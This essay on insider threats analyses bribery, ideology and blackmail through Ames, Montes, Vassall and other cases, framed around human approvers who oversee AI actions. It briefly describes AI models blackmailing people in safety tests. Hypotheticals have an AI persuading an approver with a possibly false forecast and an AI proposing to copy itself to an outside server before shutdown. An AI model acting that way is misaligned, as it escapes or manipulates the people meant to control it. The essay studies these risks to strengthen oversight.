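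The FBI arrested Ames on 21 February 1994, almost nine years after the first sale and more than four years after his colleague's report. He received a life sentence and died in a Maryland prison in January 2026, aged 84, according to PBS's *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets* (2026).

Investigators caught Ames partly because he spied long enough for his spending to stand out. Unexplained spending is a much weaker safeguard against a bribed insider with approval authority, because it appears only after the bribe is paid, and by then a single bad approval may already have done the damage.

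### When a bribe is worth taking

A simple model shows what an insider's price depends on. Let *b* be the bribe and *p* the chance of detection. *L* is everything the insider loses if caught, such as salary, reputation and freedom, expressed in money. *m* is the moral cost, meaning the sum that would just make up for having done something wrong. The model assumes that an insider who gets caught also has to give up the bribe. Someone who weighed the offer coldly would then accept it if

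(1 − p)b > pL + m

A bribe B is worth taking if (1 − p)B ≥ pL + m, where p is the chance of being caught and losing the bribe, L is the additional loss from being caught, and m is the moral cost, which the insider bears whether caught or not. The smallest bribe worth taking is therefore (pL + m)/(1 − p). With a 20 per cent chance of detection, a loss of $5 million and a moral cost of $1 million, this is $2 million divided by 0.8, or $2.5 million. If the chance of detection rises to 50 per cent, the threshold becomes $7 million.

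| Chance of detection | Smallest bribe if the loss is $5m | Smallest bribe if the loss is $10m |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.3m | $1.6m |
| 20% | $2.5m | $3.75m |
| 50% | $7m | $12m |

All the figures in the table use a moral cost of $1 million. Doubling the loss barely raises the price when detection is unlikely, because the insider doesn't expect to suffer the loss. When the chance of detection is 50%, doubling it adds $5 million to the price. This is a fairly strong argument for spending on detection before harsher penalties.

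An insider weighs the money against his own estimate of the chance of being caught. Suppose Ames felt no guilt and valued everything he stood to lose at only $1 million. Then $50,000 was worth taking only if he thought that chance was below 5 per cent. He later said he might not have started in April 1985 if he had known he would face a lie detector test the following year. He passed that test, so an unreliable check can still deter people who expect it.

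The model treats every dollar as equally valuable, but $50,000 may be worth much more than usual to someone who thinks he is about to go bankrupt. It also describes only a single decision. Once Ames had taken the first payment, he already faced prison if anyone found out, so a second sale put less at stake than the first had. This is one reason an insider who means to sell only once may continue.

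### Pay as protection

In the model, an employer can raise the bribe an approver would demand by making the job more valuable. Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) made the classic case for doing this with police and other officials. The employer monitors the officials and pays them more than they could earn elsewhere, so anyone caught taking bribes loses the job and its higher pay.

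Monitoring matters as much as pay. An approver who earns $100,000 a year more than he could get elsewhere, and expects to stay for ten years, has an extra $1 million to lose, ignoring interest. That raises the smallest bribe worth taking by $250,000 if the chance of detection is 20 per cent, by $1 million if it is 50 per cent, and not at all if it is zero.

Rasmusen (1992) suggested that higher pay might also help because people who earn more may want extra money less, and so be less tempted to steal it. He calls this "satiation", and it would work even if nobody were watching. It seems plausible for an insider in need, but much less so for a greedy one.

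The evidence on whether higher pay reduces corruption in practice is mixed. In 2010 Ghana doubled the salaries of its police, partly to stop them taking bribes from drivers, and left other officials' pay alone. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang studied the reform in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, using records of the bribes paid on truck journeys in West Africa. According to *Do higher salaries reduce corruption?*, a research summary by DRG Links, the records covered over 2,100 journeys. A smaller share of trucks had to pay at police checkpoints, but the police stopped more trucks, asked for more money and took more in total. If the officers thought they had almost no chance of being dismissed, the model would predict no fall in bribery, but it wouldn't explain a rise.

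Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani (2026) found the opposite in a much larger study, *Revisiting the Link between Politicians' Salaries and Corruption*. In many European countries, mayors get a higher salary once their town's population passes a set threshold, with an average rise of about 15 per cent. They compared towns just above and just below these thresholds, which should be much alike apart from the mayor's pay, using 2.4 million public contracts from 11 countries. They scored each contract from 0 to 1 for warning signs of corruption, such as having only one bidder or no public call for tenders.

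At the population thresholds where only the salary changed, the average score fell from about 0.12 to 0.04, a large drop but one based on just 165 municipalities. Across all thresholds, including those where other rules also changed, the score fell by only about 5 per cent. The effect was concentrated in the more corrupt regions. The scores measure suspicious contracts, not bribes, but winning bids also fell relative to the expected price, which is consistent with less corruption.

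Comparisons between countries suggest that pay matters most where it is low. In *Do higher government wages induce less corruption?*, An and Kweon (2017) found that higher pay for public servants was associated with less perceived corruption, especially outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In *Do Higher Government Wages Reduce Corruption?*, Le, de Haan and Dietzenbacher likewise found a strong effect at relatively low incomes.

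None of these studies covered well-paid staff facing a single very large offer, so they provide little evidence about the approvers who might matter most. They are more relevant to an organisation that gives approvals to low-paid contractors. A higher salary can also change what a recruiter does. Klasnja and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that bribers respond to better pay by offering more or by turning to threats. An employer who makes approvers more expensive to bribe should therefore expect some recruiters to try coercion.

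### What recent insiders were offered

The insiders in the Coinbase case earned very little. In 2024 and early 2025, criminals bribed overseas support agents, including staff at the outsourcing company TaskUs in Indore, India, to copy customer records. Others could then use the records to pose as Coinbase employees and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency, which the records alone didn't give access to. The thieves got data on more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million.

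TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month, a source told Weiss and Roberts. Braxton (2026), in a student case study, puts the bribe at $200 per picture of customer data. If that is right, three pictures would have earned a worker about a month's pay.

Claims about who took the money are still allegations. A court filing identified one TaskUs employee as the key conspirator, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*. The filing also alleged that TaskUs employees earned $500,000 from bribes, according to Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named*. TaskUs has said that two individuals illegally accessed a client's information, but it called the claims in an earlier customer lawsuit meritless. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive announced that a former customer service agent had been arrested in India,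 according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

If the $500,000 figure is correct, the bribes came to less than 0.3 per cent of Coinbase's lowest estimate of the cost. A bribe only has to be large enough for the insider to accept, which can be a tiny fraction of the harm. When someone on a modest salary gives approvals worth millions, a briber can offer much more than the salary and still profit.

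CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, said in November 2025 that it had dismissed an employee for sharing pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. The hackers involved said they had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the company's network, though they are the only source for that figure. CrowdStrike said that nobody had broken into its systems and that it had referred the matter to law enforcement.

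### Can a wealthy approver be bought?

The model gives some support to the idea that the problem disappears at higher salaries, since well-paid people have more to lose and may value extra money less. Peter Williams, who earned more than $775,000 in 2024, is a good test.

Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to Western governments. The tools exploit "zero-days", which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. In April 2022, before his promotion to general manager, he used a false name to contact Operation Zero, a Russian broker, and agreed to sell it a first tool for $240,000. Seven more followed over the next three years, one of them for $2 million. The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, and he collected about $1.3 million, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant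 Exec Who Had Everything*.

Williams told the court he had suffered from depression, burnout and financial difficulties. His brother wrote that Williams was under pressure as the family's only earner. Prosecutors replied that he had earned over $2.25 million from Trenchant during the same period, and that any money troubles came from a taste for luxury. He had spent more than $718,000 on holidays and put $300,000 towards a $1.5 million house. His lawyer said the spending was meant to make up for his long absences from his wife and children.

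Both sides could be partly right. Someone who earns $775,000 and has committed to spending more can feel real financial pressure, even if most people would call the cause greed. Higher pay seems a poor remedy, because his spending could rise with it.

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, the house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. Prosecutors asked for a further $35 million in restitution, and the court scheduled a closed hearing on it for late May 2026. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker, CyberScoop reported.

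The $35 million estimate came from Williams himself, who told FBI agents, before they confronted him, that just two of the stolen tools were worth about that much. Williams was very well paid, and he sold eight tools for little more than a tenth of what he thought two of them were worth.

Williams's case shows that a highly paid employee can be bought, but not how often this happens. Williams was well paid but not rich, and he depended on his salary. Someone with $50 million in the bank would probably want a much larger bribe, but would also have less to fear from losing a job. Company shares that an employee forfeits for misconduct would restore some of that fear.

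Wealth therefore probably raises the price of a bribe and reduces the number of buyers who can afford it. A gang that pays a few hundred dollars for each picture couldn't bribe a rich approver, but a government or a large company might still be willing to pay.

Seniority can also cancel some of the protection that pay provides. If Williams felt no guilt and valued his career and freedom at $5 million, selling at the opening price of $240,000 made sense only if he put his chance of being caught below 5 per cent. He had some reason to think it was that low, since Zero Day reports that he could see all the activity and logs on Trenchant's secure network. When the FBI warned the company in October 2024 that some of its code had leaked, Trenchant had Williams oversee the internal investigation and dismissed one of his subordinates, and Williams went on selling. A well-paid approver who controls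 the records of what he approves may therefore be cheaper to bribe than a closely watched junior.

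## Ideology and divided loyalty

An insider who acts out of ideology betrays a trust for a cause and may not want payment. Ana Montes told interrogators that she would have turned down money if Cuba had offered it. Herbig's category of divided loyalty, which has grown since the Cold War, includes such people but also some with other motives. History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, an extract from a New York Times article on one of Herbig's earlier studies, distinguishes patriotic loyalty to a foreign country from ideological loyalty. Someone who spies for the country where his parents were born may care little about its system of government. Others put a relative first, as Nathaniel Nicholson did when he collected Russian money for his imprisoned father.

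Whether an insider is loyal to a country or to a cause affects what they will do later. A patriot will probably stay loyal after a change of government, but a believer may abandon a country that gives up the cause or start helping another that serves it.

A whistleblower may share a believer's convictions, but wants to expose the wrongdoing to someone who can correct it, such as a court or an inspector general. Leaks to the press are harder to classify, because the leaker may break the law to inform the public. Herbig counts them as a type of espionage separate from the classic kind. Montes gave her information to a foreign government and wanted nobody else to know, so she was neither a whistleblower nor a press leaker.

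Honest disagreement is more common than ideological disloyalty, but the two can look the same from the outside. An approver may think a rule is foolish, argue against it and still apply it. When a government investigator asked Montes about her loyalty in 1986, she said that criticising her government's policies was her constitutional right. She was correct, and a loyal analyst could have given the same answer.

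### The pharmacist's log entry

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group uses an AI system to manage its drug supplies. The system proposes sending the group's emergency stock of an antibiotic to a town with an outbreak. The rules forbid this without the board's permission, and the board doesn't meet until Monday. The system forecasts that 40 people will die before then. The pharmacist responsible for approvals believes the forecast, approves the shipment and records it as a routine transfer.

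Ideology is the only one of the four MICE motives that fits the pharmacist, because she gains nothing and nobody has threatened or flattered her. Her cause is saving lives, which hardly anyone would call extreme, and she has no other country or employer to serve. She also knows that the rules required her to refuse, so she hasn't made an innocent mistake.

If she instead approves the same shipment but writes the real reason in the log and phones the chair of the board, she has still broken a rule and may lose her job. But the board can recall the lorry, check the forecast or decide that the rule was a bad one. She has disobeyed out of honest disagreement, whereas the false entry in the original case made her disobedience a secret breach of trust.

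The pharmacist might reply that if she had made an honest entry, the lorry would have been stopped and 40 patients would have died. That is a serious argument before the lorry leaves. Once the drugs have arrived, correcting the log can no longer endanger those patients, and by keeping quiet she mainly protects herself. She may also want to be free to do the same again, in which case the hospital group has an approver who secretly applies her own rules.

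Her sincerity doesn't show that she was right either. Suppose the shipment saves 40 lives if the forecast is correct but leads to 200 deaths if it is wrong, because no stock is left for a larger outbreak elsewhere. Approving it saves lives on average only if the forecast is more than 83 per cent likely to be correct. A pharmacist who is 90 per cent sure expects to save a net 16 lives. If people who feel that sure are right only 70 per cent of the time, approving it loses a net 32 lives on average. She can't easily tell how reliable her own confidence is, but a colleague who knew her real reason could at least question the forecast.

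The AI system supplied both the proposal and the evidence for it, so a misaligned AI could use a false forecast to create the same sincere belief. Experiments already show that AI systems can change people's minds.

### Ana Montes

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes the Montes case in detail, drawing on more than 40 transcripts of her debriefings after arrest. Montes joined the Justice Department as a clerk typist in 1979 and became a paralegal, helping to decide which government records to release. From 1982 she also studied Latin America at Johns Hopkins University. She was outraged that the United States was backing the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Most of her fellow students and professors agreed with her, so her opinions hardly made her stand out.

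One of those students was working for Cuban intelligence. In the summer of 1984 the student asked Montes to meet some friends who needed Spanish news articles about Nicaragua translated into English. This first request was even more innocent than Burkett's telephone directory, because the articles were already public. The "friends" turned out to be a Cuban intelligence official based in New York. Over dinner there that December, Montes agreed without hesitation to help Nicaragua through the Cubans. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba by way of Madrid and Prague.

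US prosecutors allege that Marta Rita Velazquez, a former federal employee, introduced Montes to Cuban intelligence, according to the Department of Justice's *Unsealed Indictment Charges Former U.S. Federal Employee with Conspiracy to Commit Espionage*. No court has tested the allegation. SPYSCAPE's *Spy on the Lam* reports that Velazquez married a Swedish Foreign Office official and has not faced trial in the United States.

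Montes had access to few useful secrets at the Justice Department, and in September 1985 she started work as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). She always insisted that the move was her own idea. But during plea negotiations in 2002, her lawyer said that the Cubans had steered her towards the DIA and helped with her application. These accounts can't both be true, which is a reason for caution about her other explanations.

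She decided early on never to carry classified documents out of the building. Instead she memorised what she read and passed it on in conversation or in notes written afterwards. From about 1986 until late 1998 she met her handlers in the Washington area, usually at restaurants. At first they met every two or three weeks. She knew the DIA might be able to trace her computer searches, so she looked only for material she could justify needing for her job.

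Montes's managers promoted her quickly in her first three years, nominated her for a civilian service award that she received in 1990, and usually gave her the difficult tasks. George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence, later gave her a certificate praising her work with other analysts on Cuba. Montes said she found the awards and promotions somewhat embarrassing.

In 1990 Nicaraguans voted out their left-wing government, and the DIA made Montes a full-time Nicaragua specialist. The vote removed her original reason for spying, but she kept supplying information about Nicaragua while looking for a way to work on Cuba, which she found in February 1993. She said the invasions of Grenada and Panama, together with the loss of Soviet support, had convinced her that Cuba might be next.

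The DIA had several chances to investigate her more closely. When she left the Justice Department, an official there suggested that her views on Nicaragua made her disloyal. In 1991 she admitted having given false information when she applied to the DIA. An internal review concluded that her honesty was still some cause for concern but noted that the lie was six years old, and she kept her access. She also passed a lie detector test.

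In April 1996 a colleague reported Montes. On 24 February, Cuba had shot down aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged for American officials to meet members of a research group who had just visited Cuba. After the attack, a representative of the research group told the press that Washington shared the blame, and the colleague suspected a Cuban operation to influence American opinion. He had also heard that Montes took a telephone call while helping the Pentagon deal with the crisis, became agitated and went home early. A DIA agent interviewed her in November. Other witnesses confirmed her account of the meeting, and the agent could not substantiate the allegation.

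The government has blacked out much of the account of how investigators identified Montes. By 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent who it thought probably worked for the CIA. One important clue was a trip to the American naval base at Guantanamo, but the Air Force routinely destroyed the relevant travel records after six months. FBI agents were eliminating leads one by one and had not yet reached the Defense Department when a chance connection pointed to Montes. A Defense Department counterintelligence official told the department's Inspector General that investigators caught her only "because we got lucky".

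The FBI wanted to keep watching Montes in the hope of finding other Cuban spies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, she was due to join a team supporting the coming war in Afghanistan, and the DIA's director refused to wait. The FBI arrested her at work on 21 September. She had noticed people following her during the previous week, but said she couldn't flee and give up on those she was helping.

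Montes pleaded guilty in March 2002, and a judge sentenced her to 25 years in prison that October. The accusations against her included revealing the identities of four American agents working on Cuba, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Cuba admits ties to jailed US intelligence analyst* (2002). No one alleged that Cuba had paid her more than nominal expenses. The Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Spy Gets 25 Years* reported that she said in court, "I obeyed my conscience rather than the law". She left prison in early 2023.

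Ideology describes Ana Belen Montes's motive better than patriotism towards Cuba does, although by the end the two may have been hard to tell apart. Her statement began with the proverb "All the world is one country", according to the Miami Herald's *Statement by Ana Belen Montes, who received 25-year sentence for spying* (2002). She presented Cuba as a weaker neighbour that needed defending, and had first agreed to spy to help Nicaragua.

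Conviction may not have been her only motive. Officials and analysts who studied the case also thought she was self-serving and wanted to retaliate against authority. Her handlers let her set conditions and treated her as a comrade, which the Department of Defense Inspector General thought suited her grand view of herself. The strongest evidence for belief is that she spied for more than 16 years without a salary from Cuba and kept going after the Nicaraguan election. Pride could have made that easier, but it doesn't explain why she would help only these two countries.

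### Nathan Laatsch

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the same agency that had employed Montes. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer it secrets. He called the Trump administration's recent actions "extremely disturbing" and said he wanted to support what the United States had once stood for. The FBI learned of the offer, and an undercover agent replied in the foreign government's place.

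Laatsch copied classified material into a notepad at his desk and hid the folded pages in his socks, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine documents on it in a park in Arlington, Virginia. The FBI arrested him on 29 May as he tried to hand over more. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 and faces up to life in prison, with sentencing due on 27 January 2027.

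A week after the first delivery, he asked for citizenship of the foreign country because he did not expect things in the United States to improve. He was "not opposed to other compensation" but said he had no need of it, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. Asking for something in return makes him a less purely ideological case than Montes, but it doesn't prove that his political reason was a pretence, since someone who thinks his country is going wrong might well want to leave it.

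Laatsch was also far easier to catch than Montes. To prove his access, he sent photographs of his government identity cards with the name and face blacked out, and investigators identified him from the details he left visible. Montes never had to advertise herself to strangers, because the Cubans had approached her.

### Why believers worry counterintelligence officers

Burkett writes that counterintelligence officers regard a spy who acts on belief as a much greater threat than one who wants money. On the recruiting side, most CIA officers can truly respect only agents who act on belief. The British intelligence officer Kim Philby spied for the Soviet Union for decades without pay and rose so high that colleagues considered him a possible head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

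Most routine checks screen for personal problems that people who spy out of belief may not have. Every year Montes's supervisor had to report any sign of problems such as heavy drinking, debt, drug use or trouble with the police, and he had nothing to report. She owned one modest flat and lived frugally. Nobody had to threaten her either. A blackmailed insider might confess to escape the arrangement, but Montes said the Cubans were "very good to me".

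The bribery model from the discussion of money can be adapted to show the problem. There, the moral cost *m* was the sum that would make up for having done something wrong. For a believer *m* is negative, because refusing is what feels wrong. With no bribe at all, she acts if the value she puts on helping the cause, *v*, satisfies

v > pL

where *p* is still the chance of detection and *L* everything she loses if caught. If she stands to lose $5 million and the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the cause has to be worth only $250,000 to her. At 50 per cent it has to be worth $2.5 million. Better detection should therefore deter believers too, unless they would accept almost any punishment. Montes said that she could not have lived with herself if she had refused, and it is difficult to put a price on that.

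A court can confiscate a bribe, as it did with Peter Williams, but it often can't undo what an insider motivated by ideology has achieved.

Belief also seems to survive hardship better than a paid arrangement does. Montes gave up most of her private life to spy for Cuba, and she kept spying after she parted ways, in about 1988, with a close friend who was also working for Cuba. But the famous cases probably make belief look more durable than it is, since a believer who gives up after a month is much less likely to become famous.

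### How belief limits a spy

Insiders who spy out of ideology often state their views openly, at least at first. Laatsch stated his politics in his first email. The Cubans found Montes because she criticised American policy in front of a fellow student. Many of her colleagues later knew her views on Nicaragua and Cuba, but none seem to have considered them extreme enough to worry about.

Montes's opinions were not a good reason for the DIA to dismiss her. Most people in her university department shared them and, as far as anyone knows, almost none of them spied. Questioning staff about their politics also teaches them to hide their views. After her 1986 interview, Montes realised she had to be much more careful about what she said. Employers who want to hear about strong objections therefore have to make it safe to voice them.

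A useful warning sign is a conflict between a particular belief and a particular decision. An approver who campaigns against animal testing can probably handle supplier payments as well as anyone, but someone else should decide whether an AI system may delete a laboratory's research records. Giving such requests to a colleague is much less intrusive than judging the approver's loyalty, and it protects the approver from suspicion.

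Believers may also refuse work that doesn't serve their cause. Montes told the Cubans that she would not pass on intelligence about countries she wasn't interested in or seek secrets outside her own job. A spy who works for money has less reason to turn down assignments. A recruiter who wants a believer to approve something unrelated to the cause therefore has to present it as part of the cause. This kind of deception worked on Gregg Bergersen, who thought he was helping Taiwan.

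### Loyalty to an AI system

All these insiders were loyal to people, or to causes that other people shared. An approver might also come to care about the AI system whose actions he is supposed to check.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's LaMDA chatbot for offensive speech, became convinced that it was sentient. LaMDA was primitive by current standards, and his job was to examine it critically. After his managers rejected the idea, he published a conversation with the chatbot and took his case to the Washington Post. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and later dismissed him.

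Lemoine broke his employer's rules openly and under his own name, after raising the matter inside the company. He therefore resembles a whistleblower much more than he resembles Montes. His case shows that an insider can take an AI system's side even when doing so seriously harms his own interests, but it is not evidence that he would have done so in secret.

Attachment to AI systems became far more visible in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the removal as losing a friend or partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. These users were customers who held no position of trust, but their public complaints got the company to reverse its decision. This suggests that affection for an AI system can influence what happens to it without anyone breaking a rule.

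Research on how people see AI systems points the same way. Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, surveyed American adults and found that in 2023 one in five believed some existing AI systems were sentient. Thirty-eight per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 per cent wanted to ban its development, so moral concern about AI doesn't always make people want more of it. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more inclined to think it had experiences. Use may produce the belief, or people who already hold it may enjoy using chatbots more. If use is the cause, approvers who work with the same system every day would be unusually likely to form the belief.

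An older experiment, *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?* (2018), tested behaviour instead of opinion. Horstmann and colleagues had volunteers complete tasks with a small humanoid robot and then told them they could switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to, and 13 of those left it on. Everyone who heard no plea switched it off. Nothing was at stake and the experimenters had left the choice to the volunteers, so leaving the robot on betrayed nobody. The result shows only that a scripted plea can lead some people to leave a robot on.

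None of this amounts to the kind of loyalty Montes had to Cuba. Someone that loyal to an AI system would accept serious risks for its sake and hide their loyalty from their employer. Such loyalty seems possible, but it may not come from ideology. An approver who does a favour for a familiar AI system may have no theory about machine consciousness and may simply not want to let it down, which is closer to ingratiation than to ideology.

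Concern for the welfare of AI systems is legitimate. Long, Sebo and colleagues argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future and that companies should prepare for it. Anthropic has a research programme on the subject and has allowed some of its models to end abusive conversations. An approver who shares this concern can argue for it at work, ask to be excused from certain decisions, or resign and campaign.

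Suppose instead that an AI system proposes copying itself to an outside server shortly before its operator plans to shut it down. The approver believes the shutdown would be a kind of killing, so he approves the copy and records it as a routine backup. He may be right, but he has still taken a decision that belonged to others and hidden it from them, as the pharmacist did. If he had recorded his real reason and refused to take part in the shutdown, his employer could have argued with him, replaced him or changed its mind.

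## Compromise and blackmail

Unlike an insider who acts from ideology, a blackmailed insider usually doesn't want to do what the other side asks, but obeys because refusing looks worse. The pressure comes from damaging material, which Russians call *kompromat*, short for "compromising materials". Gennady Gudkov, a former KGB colonel, told VICE News that it is information people would never want disclosed, and that it can make them commit crimes.

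Compromising material is also used outside Russia. Berdy (2017), a columnist on language at The Moscow Times, points out that English speakers call it dirt. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. secret recordings from his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that appeared to urge him to kill himself.

Alena Ledeneva, who studies informal power in Russia, examined kompromat in *How Russia Really Works* (2006). According to Time, her book sorts it by subject into political, economic, criminal and private material, and traces the word to secret-police jargon of the 1930s. An insider threatened with kompromat also needs to know how the material came to exist, because that affects how he can respond.

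### Where the material comes from

Some compromising material comes from things a person did without prompting and somebody else learned about, as when the Soviet secret police discovered who had been stealing fence wood in Leningrad. Others can find such material too. In safety tests, some AI models have threatened to reveal an affair they read about in company emails.

Staged material shows a real event that the blackmailer arranged. The usual example is a sexual encounter in a room with a hidden camera. But the photographs also prove that somebody set a trap, so a target who reports them is more likely to get a sympathetic hearing.

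Blackmail material can be fabricated. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes a video of an American diplomat made by the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The FSB combined real footage of him walking down a street and making a telephone call with fake scenes that appeared to show him soliciting a prostitute. The US ambassador publicly defended him. AI tools have since made fakes much cheaper to produce, which helps blackmailers but also makes it easier for a guilty person to dismiss a genuine recording.

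An insider's first betrayal can also be used for blackmail. Someone who has given a foreign service an internal telephone directory has broken a rule, and the service can prove it. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s, secretly filmed many of the people he bribed. Blackmail over a betrayal is the hardest kind to escape, because reporting the threat means confessing to the betrayal. An insider who began for money or friendship, with nothing to hide, can therefore end up being coerced.

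### Turning, removing and silencing people

A blackmailer can use kompromat (compromising material) to turn people, remove them from their jobs or keep them quiet. To turn someone, meaning to make them work for him, he has to keep the material secret, because he loses his hold once everybody has seen it. To remove someone, he usually has to publish it or convince the target that it will be published. To keep someone quiet, he may only need the target to know that it exists. Outsiders are least likely to notice this last use, because the target does nothing.

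In Russia in the 1990s, people could pay to remove a rival. Placing a damaging story in the most popular daily newspaper cost between $8,000 and $30,000, according to Good Authority, a political science website. Ledeneva put the price of a television story at $20,000 to $100,000. The Russian state has also used damaging material against its critics. Nextgov's *What to Do When the Russian Government Wants to Blackmail You* (2019) describes how opposition figures in Moscow have had to contend with hidden cameras in bedrooms and secret recordings of their conversations.

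Ledeneva's summary of her research, published by Montrose Associates (2007), lists kompromat alongside *krugovaia poruka*, a form of collusion that makes everybody in a group guilty. Each member then knows enough to ruin the others, so nobody talks. The same could happen with approvers of AI systems. If a company requires two people to sign off on a risky action, and both have already approved something improper, each has a reason to stay silent about the other.

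### John Vassall

In 1954 the British Admiralty sent John Vassall, a clerk, to work for the naval attaché at the embassy in Moscow. Vassall was gay, and sex between men was a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union. A Polish employee of the embassy befriended him and introduced him to other men. That autumn some of them took him to a private dinner, where he got drunk and someone photographed him having sex with several men.

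The KGB waited some months before using the pictures. In 1955 Soviet officials confronted Vassall with them and threatened him with prosecution and an international scandal. He agreed to cooperate and later began passing on documents from the attaché's office. He continued after returning to London in 1956, where he worked in naval intelligence, the private office of a junior minister and a branch that handled fleet matters. The police arrested him in September 1962, and he received an 18-year sentence.

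The photographs alone don't easily explain why Vassall spied for about seven years. The Soviets also paid him, and he lived in a smart London flat that a clerk's salary could hardly have covered. The judge who sentenced him thought greed was one of his compelling reasons. Vassall always put more weight on fear. He had an obvious interest in doing so, but both explanations can be true. The photographs got him to start, and the money may have made it easier to continue. By then, the documents he had handed over were also much more dangerous to him than the pictures.

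The government appointed a tribunal under Lord Radcliffe, a senior judge, to examine how Vassall had gone undetected and whether ministers or officials had protected him. Its 1963 report largely cleared his superiors. But Vassall had no safe way to report the KGB's threat. Telling the ambassador would probably have ended his career, and he had reason to fear prosecution at home as well.

### Joseph Alsop

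Joseph Alsop, one of the most influential newspaper columnists in Washington, was gay and kept it hidden. When he visited Moscow in February 1957, the KGB arranged for a young man to meet him and photographed them together in a hotel room. Soviet officers then showed Alsop the pictures and suggested that he could avoid trouble by helping them.

Alsop refused and told the American ambassador, his old friend Charles Bohlen. He left the country and wrote a detailed account for the CIA. His columns remained as hostile to the Soviet Union as before. The KGB didn't publish the photographs when he refused, but in 1970 somebody mailed copies to several people who knew him, and his career survived that too.

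Alsop's honesty let him escape Soviet blackmail, but it also gave American officials material they could use against him. The CIA passed his account to J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, who told senior members of the Eisenhower administration about it.

Comparing Alsop with Vassall makes reporting blackmail look easier than it was for most people. Alsop was rich and famous, could turn to an ambassador who was his friend, and did not need a government clearance. Vassall was a junior clerk far from home whose employer could dismiss him. This suggests that the consequences of reporting affect a person's decision at least as much as courage does, but two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

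### Yuri Skuratov

In early 1999 Yuri Skuratov, Russia's prosecutor general, was investigating corruption in the contracts to renovate the Kremlin. President Boris Yeltsin's chief of staff showed Skuratov a video of a man who looked like him in bed with two women. Skuratov submitted his resignation, giving his health as the reason.

The upper house of parliament had to approve Skuratov's departure, and on 17 March it refused. State television broadcast the tape that night. According to The Atlantic's *How Blackmail Works in Russia* (2017), "a man who looked like the head of the FSB" was rumoured to have delivered it to the channel's director. Vladimir Putin was head of the FSB at the time. On 7 April he declared on television that the tape was authentic and called for Skuratov's resignation and a more vigorous criminal investigation. Skuratov disputed the tape's authenticity.

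Yeltsin had suspended Skuratov a few days earlier, which in practice ended his control of the investigation. The upper house refused twice more that year to dismiss him and agreed only in April 2000, after Putin had won the presidency. Parliament protected Skuratov's title for a year but couldn't restore his powers, so The Cipher Brief's claim that he had no recourse is slightly too strong.

Nobody needed Skuratov's cooperation after he left, so his opponents lost nothing by publishing the tape. The KGB would have lost a productive agent by exposing Vassall. A threat of exposure is therefore easier to believe when the blackmailer wants the target removed than when the blackmailer wants the target to keep spying. A blackmailer might demand that an approver go on leave or hand over to a more compliant colleague, and an employer that watches only for bad approvals would miss this.

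### Blackmail as a system of government

The economist James Choy models blackmail as a system of government in *Kompromat* (2020). In his model, a ruler controls officials by letting them enrich themselves illegally, keeping the evidence and prosecuting those who disobey.

The arrangement resembles the pay scheme that Becker and Stigler proposed to keep officials honest, but it relies on corruption. Suppose an official could earn $20,000 a year elsewhere. If his employer pays him $100,000, he would lose $80,000 a year if dismissed. A ruler can create the same potential loss at the public's expense by paying him $20,000 and letting him collect $80,000 in bribes, and can also threaten him with prison.

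Such a ruler's threats are also more credible than a spy service's. Carrying one out has a lasting benefit, because prosecuting one official warns all the others. Skuratov's fall may have warned other prosecutors in this way, whether or not anyone intended it. A spy service that exposes an agent loses that agent, and few of its other agents will know why.

Hübert and Little (2021), in *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, examine a different benefit to leaders. Subordinates often know more than their boss and have reasons to distort what they report. If the boss holds damaging material about them, lying becomes riskier, so the boss can trust their reports more. In the model, both sides can end up better off. But the material may leak by accident, and even if it never does, people who know that an organisation controls its staff this way may think less of everyone who works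 there.

The leaks are a good reason for a company not to keep a file of its approvers' secrets to make them reliable, because an outside blackmailer would go after that file first.

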